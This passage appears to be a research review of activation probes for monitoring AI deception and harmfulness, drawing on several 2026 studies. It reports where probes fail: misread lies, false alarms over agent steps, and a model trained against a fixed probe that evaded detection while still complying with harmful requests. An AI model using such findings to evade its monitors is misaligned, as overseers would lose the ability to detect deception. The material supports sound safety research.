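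The probes were slightly less accurate but still useful. In another model whose safety training had weakened after harmless fine-tuning, blocking the responses that a probe flagged cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) from 50% to about 4%. This involved no special training to separate concepts.

Monitoring agents is harder because they take many steps, and each step can trigger a false alarm. If a probe has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent steps, its chance of raising at least one during the task is 18%. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), monitors that combined activations with externally visible information reached AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on two benchmarks, but they detected only 64% and 72% of the positive cases when thresholds were set for 5% false alarms.

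Lies are even harder to detect. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has been shown to know. A standard lie probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these cases, meaning it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked them well, but its threshold flagged none of the lies. Across the different kinds of lie, none of the six detectors tested caught half of the lies on any model when cutoffs allowed 1% false alarms on each dataset.

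They built some of the detectors by asking models to play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracting the average activations of one group from those of the other. On lies about knowledge, these directions mostly responded to the words of a denial, such as "I do not know", whether or not the denial was true. Making the directions for denial and lying orthogonal would not correct this by itself, for the same reason that a deception probe can learn to respond to anger.

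Better examples can make safety tools more reliable in cases where better separation between concepts can't. Al Zami and colleagues placed the same scripted denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, then computed the difference in activations. The resulting direction distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials clearly in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth.

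### Training a model against a probe

A developer with a working probe might penalise the model during training whenever the probe detects deception. The model could then learn to avoid detection while still deceiving. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty.

When the probe stayed fixed, it quickly stopped detecting harmful text because training shifted the activations for both harmful and benign text to the benign side of its boundary. The penalty fell to zero, but the model continued to comply with harmful requests. The two groups remained separable, so this was another threshold failure, this time caused directly by training.

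When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, one measure of the model's honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63, and to 0.75 with several linear probes at once. Harmful answers also became less common, though the model rarely refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, it gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish. Some other answers were garbled.

New linear probes fitted after the model's training could still detect both concepts. Their best AUROC was 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 before training, and 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88–0.89. However, these probes were trained and tested on a fixed set of labelled texts, not on the trained model's own attempts to deceive. On the benchmark that measured honesty under pressure, probes had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69–0.72 afterwards.

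The updated harmfulness probes rotated by up to 90° during training, so a concept can stay readable while the direction used to read it changes completely. Similarly, when Fel and colleagues penalised a fixed direction in an image model, the concept moved to a different one. Even if a concept were isolated along one axis, further training could move it, so developers would have to find it again after each round.

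### What if deception is not one direction?

All the methods for isolating a concept depend on developers being able to identify where the network represents it. If deception occupies four orthogonal directions of equal strength, isolating one leaves three quarters of the variance in the other three. Concepts represented along a curve cause a similar problem. Some models represent the days of the week as a circle, and one direction captures only half the variance of points spread evenly around a circle.

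Some evidence suggests that deception and truthfulness each have several parts. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), researchers trained probes for different types of deception. In 8 of 16 cases, the probe trained for a type was among the three best at detecting it. If the 16 probes were ranked at random, this would happen in about three cases. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes confused lying with negation. In that work, two directions, one for truth and one for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, transferred better to new data.

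This confusion can arise even when directions are orthogonal. Suppose a true statement moves the activations along a. It also moves them along b if the statement is affirmative and along −b if it is negated, where a and b are orthogonal and have length 1. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction a + b. For a true negated statement, its output is (a + b)·(a − b) = 0, so it can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones. If b were longer than a, the probe would classify negated statements backwards. Isolating a would solve the problem, but affirmative statements alone aren't enough to determine which part of a + b is a.

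Context can change the direction as well. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model may represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. This happened to information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of general facts mostly stayed the same. Steering along the same direction also had very different effects at different points in the conversation.

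However, the various forms of a concept may share enough to be worth isolating together. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies in English detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.0. Probes also transferred between role-played lies and a bluffing game, with an average score of 0.82. The models were small (at most 3.8 billion parameters), and they had been told to lie, so the shared direction might partly represent following that instruction. In the study of deception types, many probes also detected several types well, which is some evidence of a common signal of deceptive intent.

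*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reconciles the two sets of findings by showing that general and specialised truth directions can exist in the same model. The general ones detected falsehoods across many subjects, but the specialised ones were better for steering. One explanation in the paper is that a general direction is a mixture of specialised ones, and only the specialised ones affect the output. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that what works for detecting deception may not work for controlling it. A developer might therefore isolate a general direction for a monitor and find that deleting it hardly changes the model's behaviour.

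Developers could also use anchoring methods to isolate a small subspace instead of a single direction, which would take up little of a wide layer's capacity. Finding examples that cover every important form of deception would be harder, and a form missing from the examples could remain outside the subspace. A fixed subspace also would not adjust to directions that change during a conversation, so developers would have to test the monitor late in long conversations as well as on single prompts.
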